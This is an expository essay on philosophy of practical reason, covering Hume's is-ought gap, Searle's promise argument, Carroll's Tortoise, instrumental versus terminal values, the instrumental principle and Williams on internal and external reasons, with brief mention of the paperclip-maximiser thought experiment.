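Prior's shorter argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. One premise of his longer argument is not descriptive, because an S-shift can make it false. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception. If Jones pays in no possible world, he pays in no superb world, so no S-shift can make it true that he ought to pay.

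The exception is broader than it looks. Any S-shift of a model of descriptive premises is also a model of those premises, so the exception applies to every valid argument from such premises. The theorem therefore never excludes an argument that would otherwise have been valid. Humberstone raises a related worry, that the "unless" clause may make the thesis trivial. Russell replies that Hume's Law was always an intuitive principle, not an esoteric piece of mathematics.

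In Russell's logic, facts imply that Anna ought to help her neighbour only if they also imply that she cannot fail to help, and she needs no goal to do what she cannot avoid doing. This follows from the definitions. Suppose the facts leave open a possible world in which Anna does not help. We can make that the only superb world without changing the facts, and "Anna ought to help" is then false.

Humberstone's main objection is to classifying premises together. In an example he discusses from Karmo, the premises are that everything Alfie says is true and that Alfie says everyone ought to be sincere, and the conclusion is that everyone ought to be sincere. Neither premise looks moral by itself. Prior's challenge was to divide individual sentences into moral and non-moral ones so that no collection of non-moral sentences implies a moral one. Humberstone argues that Russell, by classifying the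 premises as a set, in effect concedes that this cannot be done and defends a different thesis.

He seems to be right about that, but the other thesis is the one that matters to an agent looking for goals. To conclude from Alfie's words that she ought to be sincere, she has to accept both that he said so and that he is right about everything, including ethics. Together, these two claims already commit her to a norm.

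In his review of Russell's book, Pigden argues that the theorem does not show that moral claims are neither true nor false. A theorem of the same kind separates the past from the future, and nobody concludes from it that claims about the future lack truth values. He also considers the common view that moral facts depend on other facts, so that two acts alike in every other respect must be equally right or wrong. The facts about a killing may guarantee that it was wrong, but the principle connecting those facts to its wrongness is not a truth of logic, even if it is a necessary truth, so this is no counterexample to Hume's thesis. Rationalists can therefore accept the barrier theorems and say that people know such principles by some means other than logic.

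### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle tried to cross the gap with facts about language. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argued in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith.
3. So Jones undertook an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

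Searle added premises to connect the steps, and claimed that none of them was evaluative. To get from step 1 to step 2, he relied on the fact that in English, saying these words in suitable conditions is making a promise, and on the fact that the conditions held. For example, Jones was serious, knew what he was doing and was not acting in a play. Promising is by definition undertaking an obligation, which gives step 3. For steps 4 and 5, Searle thought it a tautology that, other things being equal, people who undertake obligations are under them and ought to do what they are obliged to do. He insisted that the "ought" in step 5 is categorical, meaning that Jones ought to pay whether or not he wants something that paying would get him.

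Pigden points out that Searle's argument threatens only semantic autonomy, because it needs definitions. It would still be a striking result if anyone who understood the word "promise" could work out from plain facts what Jones ought to do.

Judith and James Thomson found a hidden norm in the phrase "other things are equal". Jones might have a relative who will die without the money, and saying that nothing like this outweighs his promise is itself a moral judgment. Searle had expected this objection and answered that the condition holds as long as nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, and that one could also move the phrase into the conclusion: "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden agrees that this qualified conclusion would still be a moral claim, so the Thomsons' objection does not defeat the argument.

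R. M. Hare's objection is more serious. He compared promising to a game. In Pigden's illustration, if Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, Searle's premises imply only that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. To drop the reference to the rules, we need to add the premise that people ought to follow them.

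Searle tried to block this move by distinguishing two questions. He thought that for someone who accepts the institution of promising, asking whether people ought to keep their promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Whether we ought to have the institution at all is a separate question, which someone has to ask from outside it. He also discussed an anthropologist who reports only that, according to the natives, Jones ought to pay. Searle replied that one can read the steps of his argument this way but does not have to.

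This does not rescue the derivation, because a person can understand an institution and still reject it. Suppose she thinks that promises never create real obligations. If "promise" just means a move in a social practice, she can agree that Jones promised and deny that he ought to pay. If the word implies a real obligation, she will deny that Jones promised anything merely by saying those words, so Searle needs a norm to get from step 1 to step 2.

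### The Tortoise's refusal

Even if someone found a valid argument from true premises to a goal, an agent would still have to draw the conclusion. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise asks Achilles to consider a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
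- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this as a further premise, C. The Tortoise grants C, but points out that he has not yet granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

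Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to turn a rule of inference into another premise. However many premises a person accepts, at some point she has to actually infer something from them. (Dreier's point that a further desire cannot make someone take the means to her ends has the same form.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, concludes from considerations like these that any argument, however convincing we find it, would fail to convince some possible mind (*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, 2008). One of his reasons is that there are so many possible minds. If we count only those that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is weak support by itself, since some claims are true of all these minds, such as the claim that each can be specified in a trillion bits or less.

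His better reason is that a mind is a physical system, and its agreement with an argument is a physical event. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees. An engineer could build an almost identical system with an extra mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment, and this system would not agree. Whether an argument compels a mind therefore depends on how the mind works.

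Yudkowsky thinks a mind must be disposed to make inferences from the start, because no argument could persuade a rock to begin. He adds that a mind that concludes an act is right will do nothing about it unless it is also disposed to act on such conclusions. He was writing mainly against people who expect any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the true morality and obey it.

### Whether goals are worse off than beliefs

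Yudkowsky argued that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and some readers took this to show that there are no objective moral truths. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), a post by another writer, replies that if this inference worked, it would also apply to mathematics and physics. Some possible minds reject basic rules of logic. Others reason counter-inductively, expecting something to happen less often the more often it has happened, and they can defend this method on the grounds that it has never worked before. A mind could also believe in young-earth creationism whatever the evidence, but this gives us no reason to doubt that the earth has a definite age.

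Yudkowsky had made a similar point about probability. After seeing four red balls and one white one drawn from a barrel, one reasoner might put the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7, while another puts it at 2/7. Both may be following Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. They differ because they started with different assumptions about the barrel, and nobody can reason without starting assumptions.

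So the existence of a mind that nobody can persuade does not show that a claim is false or arbitrary. If goals are harder to justify by reason than beliefs are, there must be another explanation. One commenter on the 2013 post suggested that, although perhaps no argument would persuade a rock, any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, but it would not have to start valuing life or beauty. The commenter's example was a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only terminal value is paperclips.

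Other commenters asked whether "sane" just meant "reasons the way we do". One answer was that a sane mind tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. But if there are moral truths, a paperclip maximiser that misses them seems to fall short of this standard. The usual reply was that the maximiser could know exactly what is moral and not care.

According to that reply, the difference lies in motivation. A counter-inductive mind will keep making false predictions, so it will probably fail to achieve its own goals, even if we can never convince it of this. A paperclip maximiser with accurate beliefs need not fail to achieve its goals. Humeans about reasons can fairly appeal to this asymmetry.

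It measures failure only by goals the agent already has, so it does not settle the matter in their favour. A rationalist thinks an agent can also fail by lacking a goal that reason requires, however many paperclips it makes. She then has to explain where that requirement comes from, and the barrier theorems imply that she cannot derive it by logic from purely descriptive premises. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard start instead from what they think anyone who acts is already committed to.

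## How value passes from ends to means

Even if an agent cannot logically derive goals from facts, she can still reason from the goals she has. People want most things as means to something else, and hardly anyone disputes that reasoning can show them which means to take. It is harder to say where the value of a means comes from, and why it would be irrational not to take it.

### Chocolate and car keys

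Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between means and ends in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A man wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away sells it. He has to drive there and needs his keys to get into the car, so he puts them in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. He takes the keys out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza.

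Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to him, the drive itself is worth −1, and he thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the shop has chocolate. Driving there is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 overall. If he has no other use for the keys and no other way to get chocolate, the keys are worth 8 too. After the news, the probability is 0, so driving would be worth 0 × 10 − 1 = −1. He stays at home, and the keys are worth 0. Chocolate is still worth 10 to him, so the keys lost their value only because his belief about the shop changed.

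The value of a means also depends on the alternatives. If the man had known all along that he could order a pizza worth 6 to him after subtracting its price, the keys would have been worth only 8 − 6 = 2, because without them he would have ordered the pizza.

Terminal values do not depend on beliefs in this way, but other values can still outweigh them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would want to keep it away from her. He would not save her if he thought that doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, because he also cares about everyone else, but he would still value her life for its own sake.

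Yudkowsky regards instrumental values as shortcuts in planning. An ideal planner could work out the consequences of every possible action and would need to value only the outcomes. People cannot do this, so they remember that getting into a car is usually useful. They also know when to ignore the shortcut, so they would not rip off the door with a steam shovel to get in. In abstract discussions, though, people sometimes forget that an instrumental value depends on the outcome it serves. They may think, for example, that a creature whose only terminal value was leaving descendants would starve unless it also valued food for its own sake.

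Many of the things people call their goals are instrumental, and facts can count for or against them. If one person wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and another opposes a ban because she thinks it would increase crime, evidence about how a ban affects crime could in principle settle their dispute, even if they disagree about why crime is bad.

A thing can also derive value from something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata, though the measure is part of the performance, not a cause of it. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, prefers to keep "means" for its everyday sense. In an example he adapts from Korsgaard, someone treasures a scarf that a friend gave her, though she rarely wears it and has warmer ones. The scarf's value to her derives from the friendship, but she does not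 use it to bring anything about.

### Whether the chain has to end

The appendix to Hume's second *Enquiry* that posed a problem for Millgram contains a well-known argument that some things must have value for their own sake. Hume wrote that a man asked why he exercises will say he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume concluded that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, so people must want something on its own account. Aristotle had argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain".

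If something matters only as a means, its value is the value of what it leads to multiplied by the chance of getting there. In an endless chain where each thing matters only because it has a 0.9 chance of producing the next, the chance of getting fifty steps along is about 0.005, and it keeps shrinking after that. Unless the values further along grow without limit, the first thing in the chain is worth nothing.

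Every chain of wants may have an end without all chains sharing the same one, just as every road may end somewhere without all roads ending in the same town. Aristotle therefore needs further arguments for the single highest good he goes on to look for. The regress argument also doesn't show that whatever lies at the end of a chain is worth wanting. Hume thought the chain stops at something that agrees with human sentiment, but a rationalist can accept the same argument and say the chain stops at something good.

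A rival view is that values support one another and none is more basic than the rest. For example, a woman might run to stay healthy, stay healthy so that she can work, and work partly to pay for holidays on which she goes running. Some philosophers think that beliefs justify one another in a similar way, without any foundation. The American philosopher John Dewey came close to this view of values in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He thought that people form aims to deal with a particular problem, and judge those aims partly by what achieving them requires and what they lead to. On his account, people stop deliberating when they have found a way to solve the problem, and do not need to reach an ultimate end.

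Whether this works for values depends on what "support" means. Suppose running matters to her only because it has a chance *p* of keeping her healthy, and health matters only because it has a chance *q* of letting her go on running. Then:

- value of running = *p* × value of health
- value of health = *q* × value of running
- so value of running = *p* × *q* × value of running

If either chance is less than 1, the only solution is that both are worth nothing. If both are certain, any number satisfies the equations, so the loop does not determine what running is worth. Now suppose she also values each of them at 1 for its own sake, and both chances are 0.5. Each is then worth 2, because 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. Mutual support can add to existing value but cannot create it. The blog post *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010) makes the same point about reasons: a theory on which reasons only pass from ends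 to means is like an irrigation system with no water.

A defender of the network could answer that the value belongs to a whole life in which running, health and work fit together. This is a serious alternative to a list of separate ultimate ends. But someone who values such a life values it for its own sake, and Hume's and Aristotle's arguments require only that something be valued in that way.

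### Means that become ends

Something people first want only as a means can also become something they want for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, since all its worth comes from what it will buy. Yet many people, misers most of all, come to want money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill explained the change by association, because people get used to connecting money with the pleasures it brings. He thought people come to love virtue for its own sake in the same way, with much better results.

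A miser and a careful saver may behave alike for years. To tell them apart, we can ask what each would do if the money became worthless. The saver would lose interest in it, as the man with the car keys did. A miser who kept counting his coins would have acquired a new terminal value. People cannot always answer such questions about themselves, and Yudkowsky compares tracing the origins of one's values to archaeology.

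If the miser has no false beliefs, a Humean can say that his love of money gets in the way of other things he wants, but not that it is itself contrary to reason. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving this would take so much effort that she could achieve nothing else she cares about. She knows it is hopeless, but as long as she wants it, she keeps trying. Hubin concludes that she has an instrumental reason to stop wanting it. This criticizes a terminal value only for how having it affects her other goals, and does not imply that the relationship would not be worth having.

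### What a reason for an end implies about the means

What a means is worth to an agent is a separate question from whether she has a normative reason to take it. Joseph Raz held that when someone has an undefeated reason to do something, she also has a reason to follow any one of the possible plans that would help her do it. Humeans and rationalists can both accept a principle like this, since it leaves open where reasons for ends come from. But it is surprisingly hard to state correctly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects problem cases.

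Suppose I have a reason to relieve my hunger. Killing myself would be a sufficient means of doing so. Broome takes this to show that a reason for an end does not support every sufficient means to it. Others accept that I would have a reason to kill myself, and think this sounds absurd only because that reason is so heavily outweighed that nobody would bother to mention it.

Restricting the principle to necessary means still leaves a difficulty. For example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he has to accept the invitation to do so. But if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. Suppose the review is worth 10, there is a 0.1 chance that he would write it, and accepting loses 3 in value because it shuts out a more reliable reviewer. Accepting is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. For a colleague with a 0.9 chance of finishing, it would be worth 6. This suggests that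 Procrastinate should decline, even though accepting is necessary for something he ought to do. Kiesewetter objects that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do.

Applying such principles repeatedly can also lead to absurd results. Suppose I have a reason to post a letter. To post it, I must either post it or burn it, so I have a reason to do one or the other. Burning it is sufficient for doing one or the other, so I have a reason to burn it. If reasons always passed to both necessary and sufficient means, a reason to do one thing would produce a reason to do anything else. Raz's wording is better in this respect, because burning the letter doesn't help me post it, but his principle still covers the case of hunger.

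### Two forms of the instrumental principle

People can also go wrong about means whether or not they have any reason to pursue the end. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, describes a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes that to do so he must intend to register online. Registration is about to close, others have pointed this out to him, and he still does not intend to register. Something is wrong with this combination of attitudes even if the race is a waste of time. The *instrumental principle* is the coherence requirement that he violates, and philosophers state it in two ways:

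- *Narrow scope:* If you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, you intend the means.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, use symbols to distinguish the narrow principle from the wide one. Let *E* stand for having the end and the belief that the means is necessary, *M* for intending the means, and *R* for "rationality requires that". The narrow principle is *E* → *R*(*M*), and the wide principle is *R*(*E* → *M*). If *E* is true, the narrow principle implies *R*(*M*), so the swimmer is required to intend to register. The wide principle does not imply this, because he can also satisfy it by giving up the race or by ceasing to believe that he has to register.

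Both versions refer to *intending* the means for a reason. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she does not have to intend the pain, even if she believes she cannot pull the tooth without causing it.

The main objection to the narrow principle concerns *bootstrapping*, which Michael Bratman discussed in 1981. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow principle, rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend the murder, and all he did to bring this about was form a wicked intention to stay in power. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires*, finds it incredible that someone could give himself a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it. The wide principle seems to avoid the problem,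 because the ruler could satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes how the problem can return. If the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his ambition or his belief, he can satisfy the wide principle only by intending the murder. If he ought to satisfy it, and "ought" passes to necessary means, he ought to intend the murder after all. Bratman replies that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that matter. But a ruler who does not know he is stuck might reflect carefully and then decide on the murder, which looks a lot like self-government. A simpler reply is to deny that there is always a reason to be coherent.

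The *symmetry* objection is that the wide principle treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. Suppose the swimmer finds registration forms tedious and persuades himself, without evidence, that he can race without one. He now satisfies the wide principle just as well as if he had registered, yet he has reasoned badly. Defenders of the wide principle answer that he breaks a separate rule against basing beliefs on such grounds. This seems right, because a principle can be sound even if someone can satisfy it by breaking a different one.

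### Korsgaard, Hampton and the Humean replies

Modern Humeans accept the instrumental principle but say that all reasons come from what people desire or care about. The American philosophers Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard argued that these two commitments do not fit together. Finlay, in *Against All Reason* (2009), reconstructs the basic argument:

1. People ought to take the means to their ends, whatever they desire.
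2. So this "ought" does not come from any particular desire.
3. It does not come from a universal desire to take the means to one's ends either. Any such desire would be contingent, and a person who lacked it would still be irrational if she ignored the means.
4. So the principle is a norm of reason that does not depend on desire.
5. Anyone who accepts one such norm has no principled ground for ruling out others.

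Hampton added that an "ought" that depends on a desire is not itself a desire. If it is mysterious how reason could have authority over someone who does not want to be moral, it should be equally mysterious how reason could have authority over someone who will not take the means to her own ends.

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued for the stronger conclusion that no one can be required to take the means to his ends unless some ends are also required. Hubin sets out the dilemma she used. If a person's ends are whatever he pursues, he can never fail to pursue them, and the instrumental principle cannot guide him. If his ends can differ from what he pursues, the Humean has to say that he ought to follow his real ends rather than his temptations, but that is a claim about which ends to follow and so goes beyond a principle about means.

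Hubin replies that the Humean theory always had two parts. The first, which nearly everyone accepts, is that reasons pass from ends to means. The second is that reasons originate in what the agent values for its own sake. A Humean who says that people ought to pursue what they really want is only repeating the second part. She also does not have to infer people's ends from their behaviour. For example, Amelia regularly says things that start arguments with her mother, though she does not want to argue.

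This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it does not refute Hampton. "You have reason to do what serves your values" is a norm, and no desire makes it true. The philosopher Warren Quinn asked why it should be true. He could not see how a disposition to switch on radios, like that of the man in Holton's example, would give anyone a reason to do so. Hubin answers that being disposed to do something is not the same as valuing it, since people are also disposed to fall asleep in meetings. But even if the man also regretted missing radios and felt pleasure when one came on, Quinn could still ask why this would give him a reason to switch them on.

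Korsgaard's own explanation starts from what it is to will an end. On her view, a person who wills an end, and does not merely want it, commits herself to taking the means. If she then ignores the means, she fails to live up to her own commitment. R. Jay Wallace objects that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and it is hard to see how they have prescribed these ends to themselves. They can still be incoherent in pursuing them. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression derail her would never will anything, and so would not exist as an agent. At most, this gives people a reason not to be incoherent all the time. One lapse would not destroy anyone's agency. (Korsgaard goes on to argue that the same considerations lead to moral ends.)

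Dreier's 1997 argument gives the Humean a better reply. She can accept that the instrumental principle does not come from a desire and still treat it as a special case, because nobody can give reasons to a person who does not follow it. However, a person who does not care about morality or her own future could still respond to reasons. The Humean therefore has a principled ground for accepting this norm and no others that do not come from desires, so step 5 of the argument against her fails.

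This answer has two difficulties. Peter Railton used a comparison with Carroll's Tortoise to argue that a sceptic who asks "Why should I be rational?" is already committed to instrumental rationality. Ralph Wedgwood replied that the sceptic may have the capacity to take means to ends and still ask why she should use it, so the fact that a capacity is indispensable does not explain its authority. Troy Jollimore questioned the parallel with belief. A person who refuses to draw the obvious conclusion from her evidence still has a reason to believe it. If so, someone who ignores the means to her ends might also have reasons to act, even though she cannot respond to them.

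### Finlay, Raz and Kolodny against the principle

Finlay rejects step 1 instead. He argues that nobody can break the instrumental principle, and that a rule nobody can break gives no guidance. He first looks for a version that people could reasonably be required to follow. It cannot require everyone who wants an end to take the means, because someone might value world peace and believe that the only way to get it is to slaughter half of humanity. She should not do that, but she need not stop valuing peace. The principle therefore has to apply to what people intend, and has to allow them to give up the intention. This version is close to the wide principle.

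Finlay then argues that intending an end already includes intending whatever one believes to be the necessary means. A man who turns on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten may know that he will also startle the fish, but he does not intend to startle them. If circumstances changed, he would adjust his plans so as to light the room, whether or not this startled the fish. Finlay thinks that intending something is adjusting one's plans in this way to bring it about, and that someone who did not do this for the necessary means would not really intend the end.

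Finlay applies this to a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. He cannot imagine that she still intends never to smoke again. She may have given up her resolution, resolved instead to make this cigarette her last, or deceived herself about what she is doing. *Against All Reason* proposes that each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means, in place of a general norm.

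Finlay is probably right about many familiar examples, but Brunero's swimmer is harder to explain away. He may have told his friends that he will race, arranged his evening around it and refused other invitations, all of which suggests that he still intends to swim. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a position in between, on which a person who intends an end must have some disposition to revise her attitudes once she is fully aware that they clash. She can then be incoherent, and so break the principle, while she is distracted or avoids thinking about the clash, but it would be very hard to remain so once she saw her own attitudes clearly.

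In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) denies that there is a special form of rationality concerning means and ends. A teacher may believe that he ought to care how well he teaches but fail to care. Another may care, and believe that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but fail to write them. Raz thinks both show the same kind of weakness, though only the second fails to take a means. He accepts that people have reasons to take means, but thinks these reasons come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing, not from having adopted it. On his view, incoherence is a sign that someone's capacities are not working well, as blurred vision is, but this does not give her a reason to be coherent on every occasion. For example, a man who cannot shake off his intention to kill his boss has no reason to carry it out efficiently.

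Niko Kolodny has argued that someone who is incoherent about means and ends already has some attitude that their reasons do not support. Perhaps the swimmer ought to register, or ought not to intend to race, or has no good evidence that he must register. These reasons explain what has gone wrong, and there is no further reason to be coherent as such. On this account, when we call someone irrational, we point out what they already think they have reason to do, which is why the charge seems to have authority.

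Optional ends are a problem for Kolodny's argument. Suppose it would be fine for a woman either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home. She intends to go and correctly believes that she must get on her bike to do so, but does not intend to get on it. Her reasons permit each of these attitudes, yet together they are incoherent. Kiesewetter answers that keeping an intention one won't carry out is wasteful, so the woman does go against a reason. This may be true, but the incoherence would be just as obvious if the waste were tiny.

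The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another case against Kolodny. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She acts against her own judgment about her reasons, but her plans now fit together. She seems to have satisfied some requirement, though she seems to have had no reason to satisfy it in this way. The instrumental principle may therefore be a real standard of coherence that does not always give people reasons. A Humean could accept such a standard without conceding that reason alone gives anyone a reason to act, but would still need to answer Quinn's question about why the things a person happens to value give that person reasons.

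## How deliberation can change an agent's ends

Amelia's reason to stop wanting a good relationship with her mother was only instrumental, but people also change what they want by thinking about the ends themselves. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) explained how someone with broadly Humean views can allow for this. He then argued that people have only the reasons they could discover through such thinking.

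### Williams on what deliberation can do

Williams began with a simple model, on which a person has a reason to do something if it would satisfy one of her desires. But desires can rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he does, and he acts rationally given that belief. Williams still denied that the man has a reason to drink it, and held that he only thinks he does.

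People can also have reasons they don't know about. Smith imagines someone who wants to buy a Picasso but doesn't realise the painting in front of him is one. He has a reason to buy it, but he isn't yet motivated to.

Williams used S for an agent's *subjective motivational set*. It contains her desires, but also her loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things. None of these has to be selfish. On his account, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her S could motivate her to do it.

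This deliberation includes much more than finding means. Suppose a newly retired woman plans to move to a coastal village. She may learn that the friends she hoped to join have left, and drop the plan. She may imagine a February evening there so vividly that she no longer wants to go, or imagine singing in a choir and find for the first time that she wants to. If she wants both to travel and to look after a grandchild who is due next year, she can travel first. If she can't do both, she can ask which matters more to her, and Williams pointed out that she can do this without measuring them on a common scale. She may also want an entertaining evening and have to decide what would count as one. Williams called the answer a *constitutive solution*, because a concert, for example, would be the entertaining evening rather than a cause of it.

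Williams accepted an awkward consequence of his view. A person who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if she still has no interest in taking it after correcting her false beliefs and deliberating as well as she can. He added that we seldom know anyone to be in this position. When we tell someone that she has a reason to take her medicine, we usually suspect that at some level she wants to be well.

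### Making a vague end definite

Williams credited the philosopher Aurel Kolnai with the point that discovering a means is not in itself practical reasoning. A chemist who finds out what would poison a reservoir has learned about causes but has not begun to reason about what to do. The title of Kolnai's essay, "Deliberation is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what promotes their ends.

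The British philosopher David Wiggins thought Aristotle's remark was less restrictive than it sounds, because what promotes an end includes what would count as achieving it. People often start with a vague goal, such as wanting a worthwhile job. The hard part is to describe the goal specifically enough to act on it and still find it worth pursuing.

For example, a man who wants to be a good father may at first take this to mean earning as much as he can. When he notices that his children hardly know him, he may decide that it means being at home in the evenings. He had no clear idea of his end at the start, so he has worked out what the end is rather than found a better means to it. A Humean can say that he tested each description against other things he cares about, while a rationalist can say that he found out what being a good father really is. Specification of this kind is a common way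 of reasoning about ends, but it does not show which of the two views is right.

### A model of changing preferences

Williams did not try to say precisely how imagination changes what people want. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) offers a formal model that can describe this change. Economists usually treat a person's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed, so new information can change only her choice of how to satisfy them. Dietrich and List let these preferences change. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options are *motivationally salient*, meaning that she focuses on them when forming her preferences. Her preferences change when different properties become salient, while her *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, stays the same.

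Let *M* be the set of properties that are salient to her. She likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* exactly when she ranks the salient properties of *x* at least as high as the salient properties of *y*:

*x* ≽<sub>M</sub> *y* if and only if {*P* in *M* : *x* has *P*} ≥ {*P* in *M* : *y* has *P*}

In their example, an agent chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Her weighing relation is

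{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

Suppose she has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy cake that is not sweet.

| Salient to her | Sweet cake counts as | Healthy cake counts as | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | {sweet} | { } | the sweet cake |
| Sweetness and health | {sweet} | {healthy} | the healthy cake |

At first she thinks only about sweetness, and she prefers the sweet cake because {sweet} ranks above the empty set. Then health becomes salient too. The healthy cake now counts as {healthy}, which ranks above {sweet}, so her preference reverses. She need not have learned anything new about either cake, and she ranked {healthy} above {sweet} all along. If health is worth 2 points and sweetness 1, the sweet cake wins 1 to 0 before the change and loses 2 to 1 after it.

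Preferences have to meet two conditions to fit the model:

- The agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties.
- If further properties become salient, her preference between two options that both lack them does not change.

Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild assumption about which sets of properties can be salient, a single weighing relation generates all the agent's preferences if and only if she meets both conditions. They also answer the objection that the model is flexible enough to explain any behaviour. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, she can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference, so evidence that she distinguishes more would count against the model with that limit.

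Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, apply the model to deliberation. In their example, a policy maker favours invading an oil-producing country because it would secure cheap oil. He knows in the abstract that invasion means war, but he has no real sense of what war is like. A survivor's account might give him that sense, and he might then prefer to invest in renewable energy. This is close to what Williams had in mind when he wrote about imagination. Dietrich and List do not commit to one theory of how a consideration comes to motivate someone. Having the concept of war might be enough, or the policy maker might have to understand war vividly, or simply attend to it.

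Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, argues that the model needs such a theory. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If we say that only the cup's colour is salient to her, we still predict her choice correctly, though she does not care about the colour. We could rule this out by defining the salient properties as her reasons, but then we could not use salience to explain what her reasons are.

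This objection limits what the model explains, but the model can still describe how preferences can reverse. Dietrich and List also leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation itself. This limit matters more to whether reason can justify ends, because if deliberation cannot change that relation, every new preference comes from a ranking the agent already had.

### Owen Wingrave and external reasons

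Williams called a statement about someone's reasons *external* if its truth does not depend on anything in that person's S. His example is Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to join, and they would not withdraw this even if they learned that no deliberation from his S would lead him to enlist.

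Williams argued that such statements are false, or at best unclear:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain why he did.
2. An external reason cannot explain this by itself, because it was supposedly there while Owen had no motivation to join. At most, his coming to believe in it could explain his action.
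3. Once he believes that family honour is a reason to join, he probably has some motivation to do so, and an internal reason statement is true of him. So anything special about external reasons must lie in how he comes to believe in them.
4. It is not enough for his family to sway him with moving speeches. He has to come to the belief by considering the matter correctly. The external statement therefore implies that, if he deliberated rationally, he would be motivated to join whatever his motivations were beforehand.
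5. But rational deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If it could lead him from these to joining, the reason was internal all along. If it could not, he has no rational way to arrive at the new motivation.

One might reply that Owen has a starting point, because every rational agent has a general disposition to do what she believes she has reason to do. Williams answered that this only postpones the problem. We still need to know what Owen would be believing if he believed he had a reason to join, and the only answer so far is that he would be motivated to join if he deliberated rationally.

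Williams thought we could still call someone like Owen cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be better if he acted differently. But those who insist on external reasons seem to want to call him irrational as well, and Williams thought this was bluff. He also admitted that there is no sharp line between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so it is often unclear what someone could reach by deliberating. That vagueness is harmless if reasons are somewhat vague too, but it makes it hard to be sure that any particular person lacks a reason.

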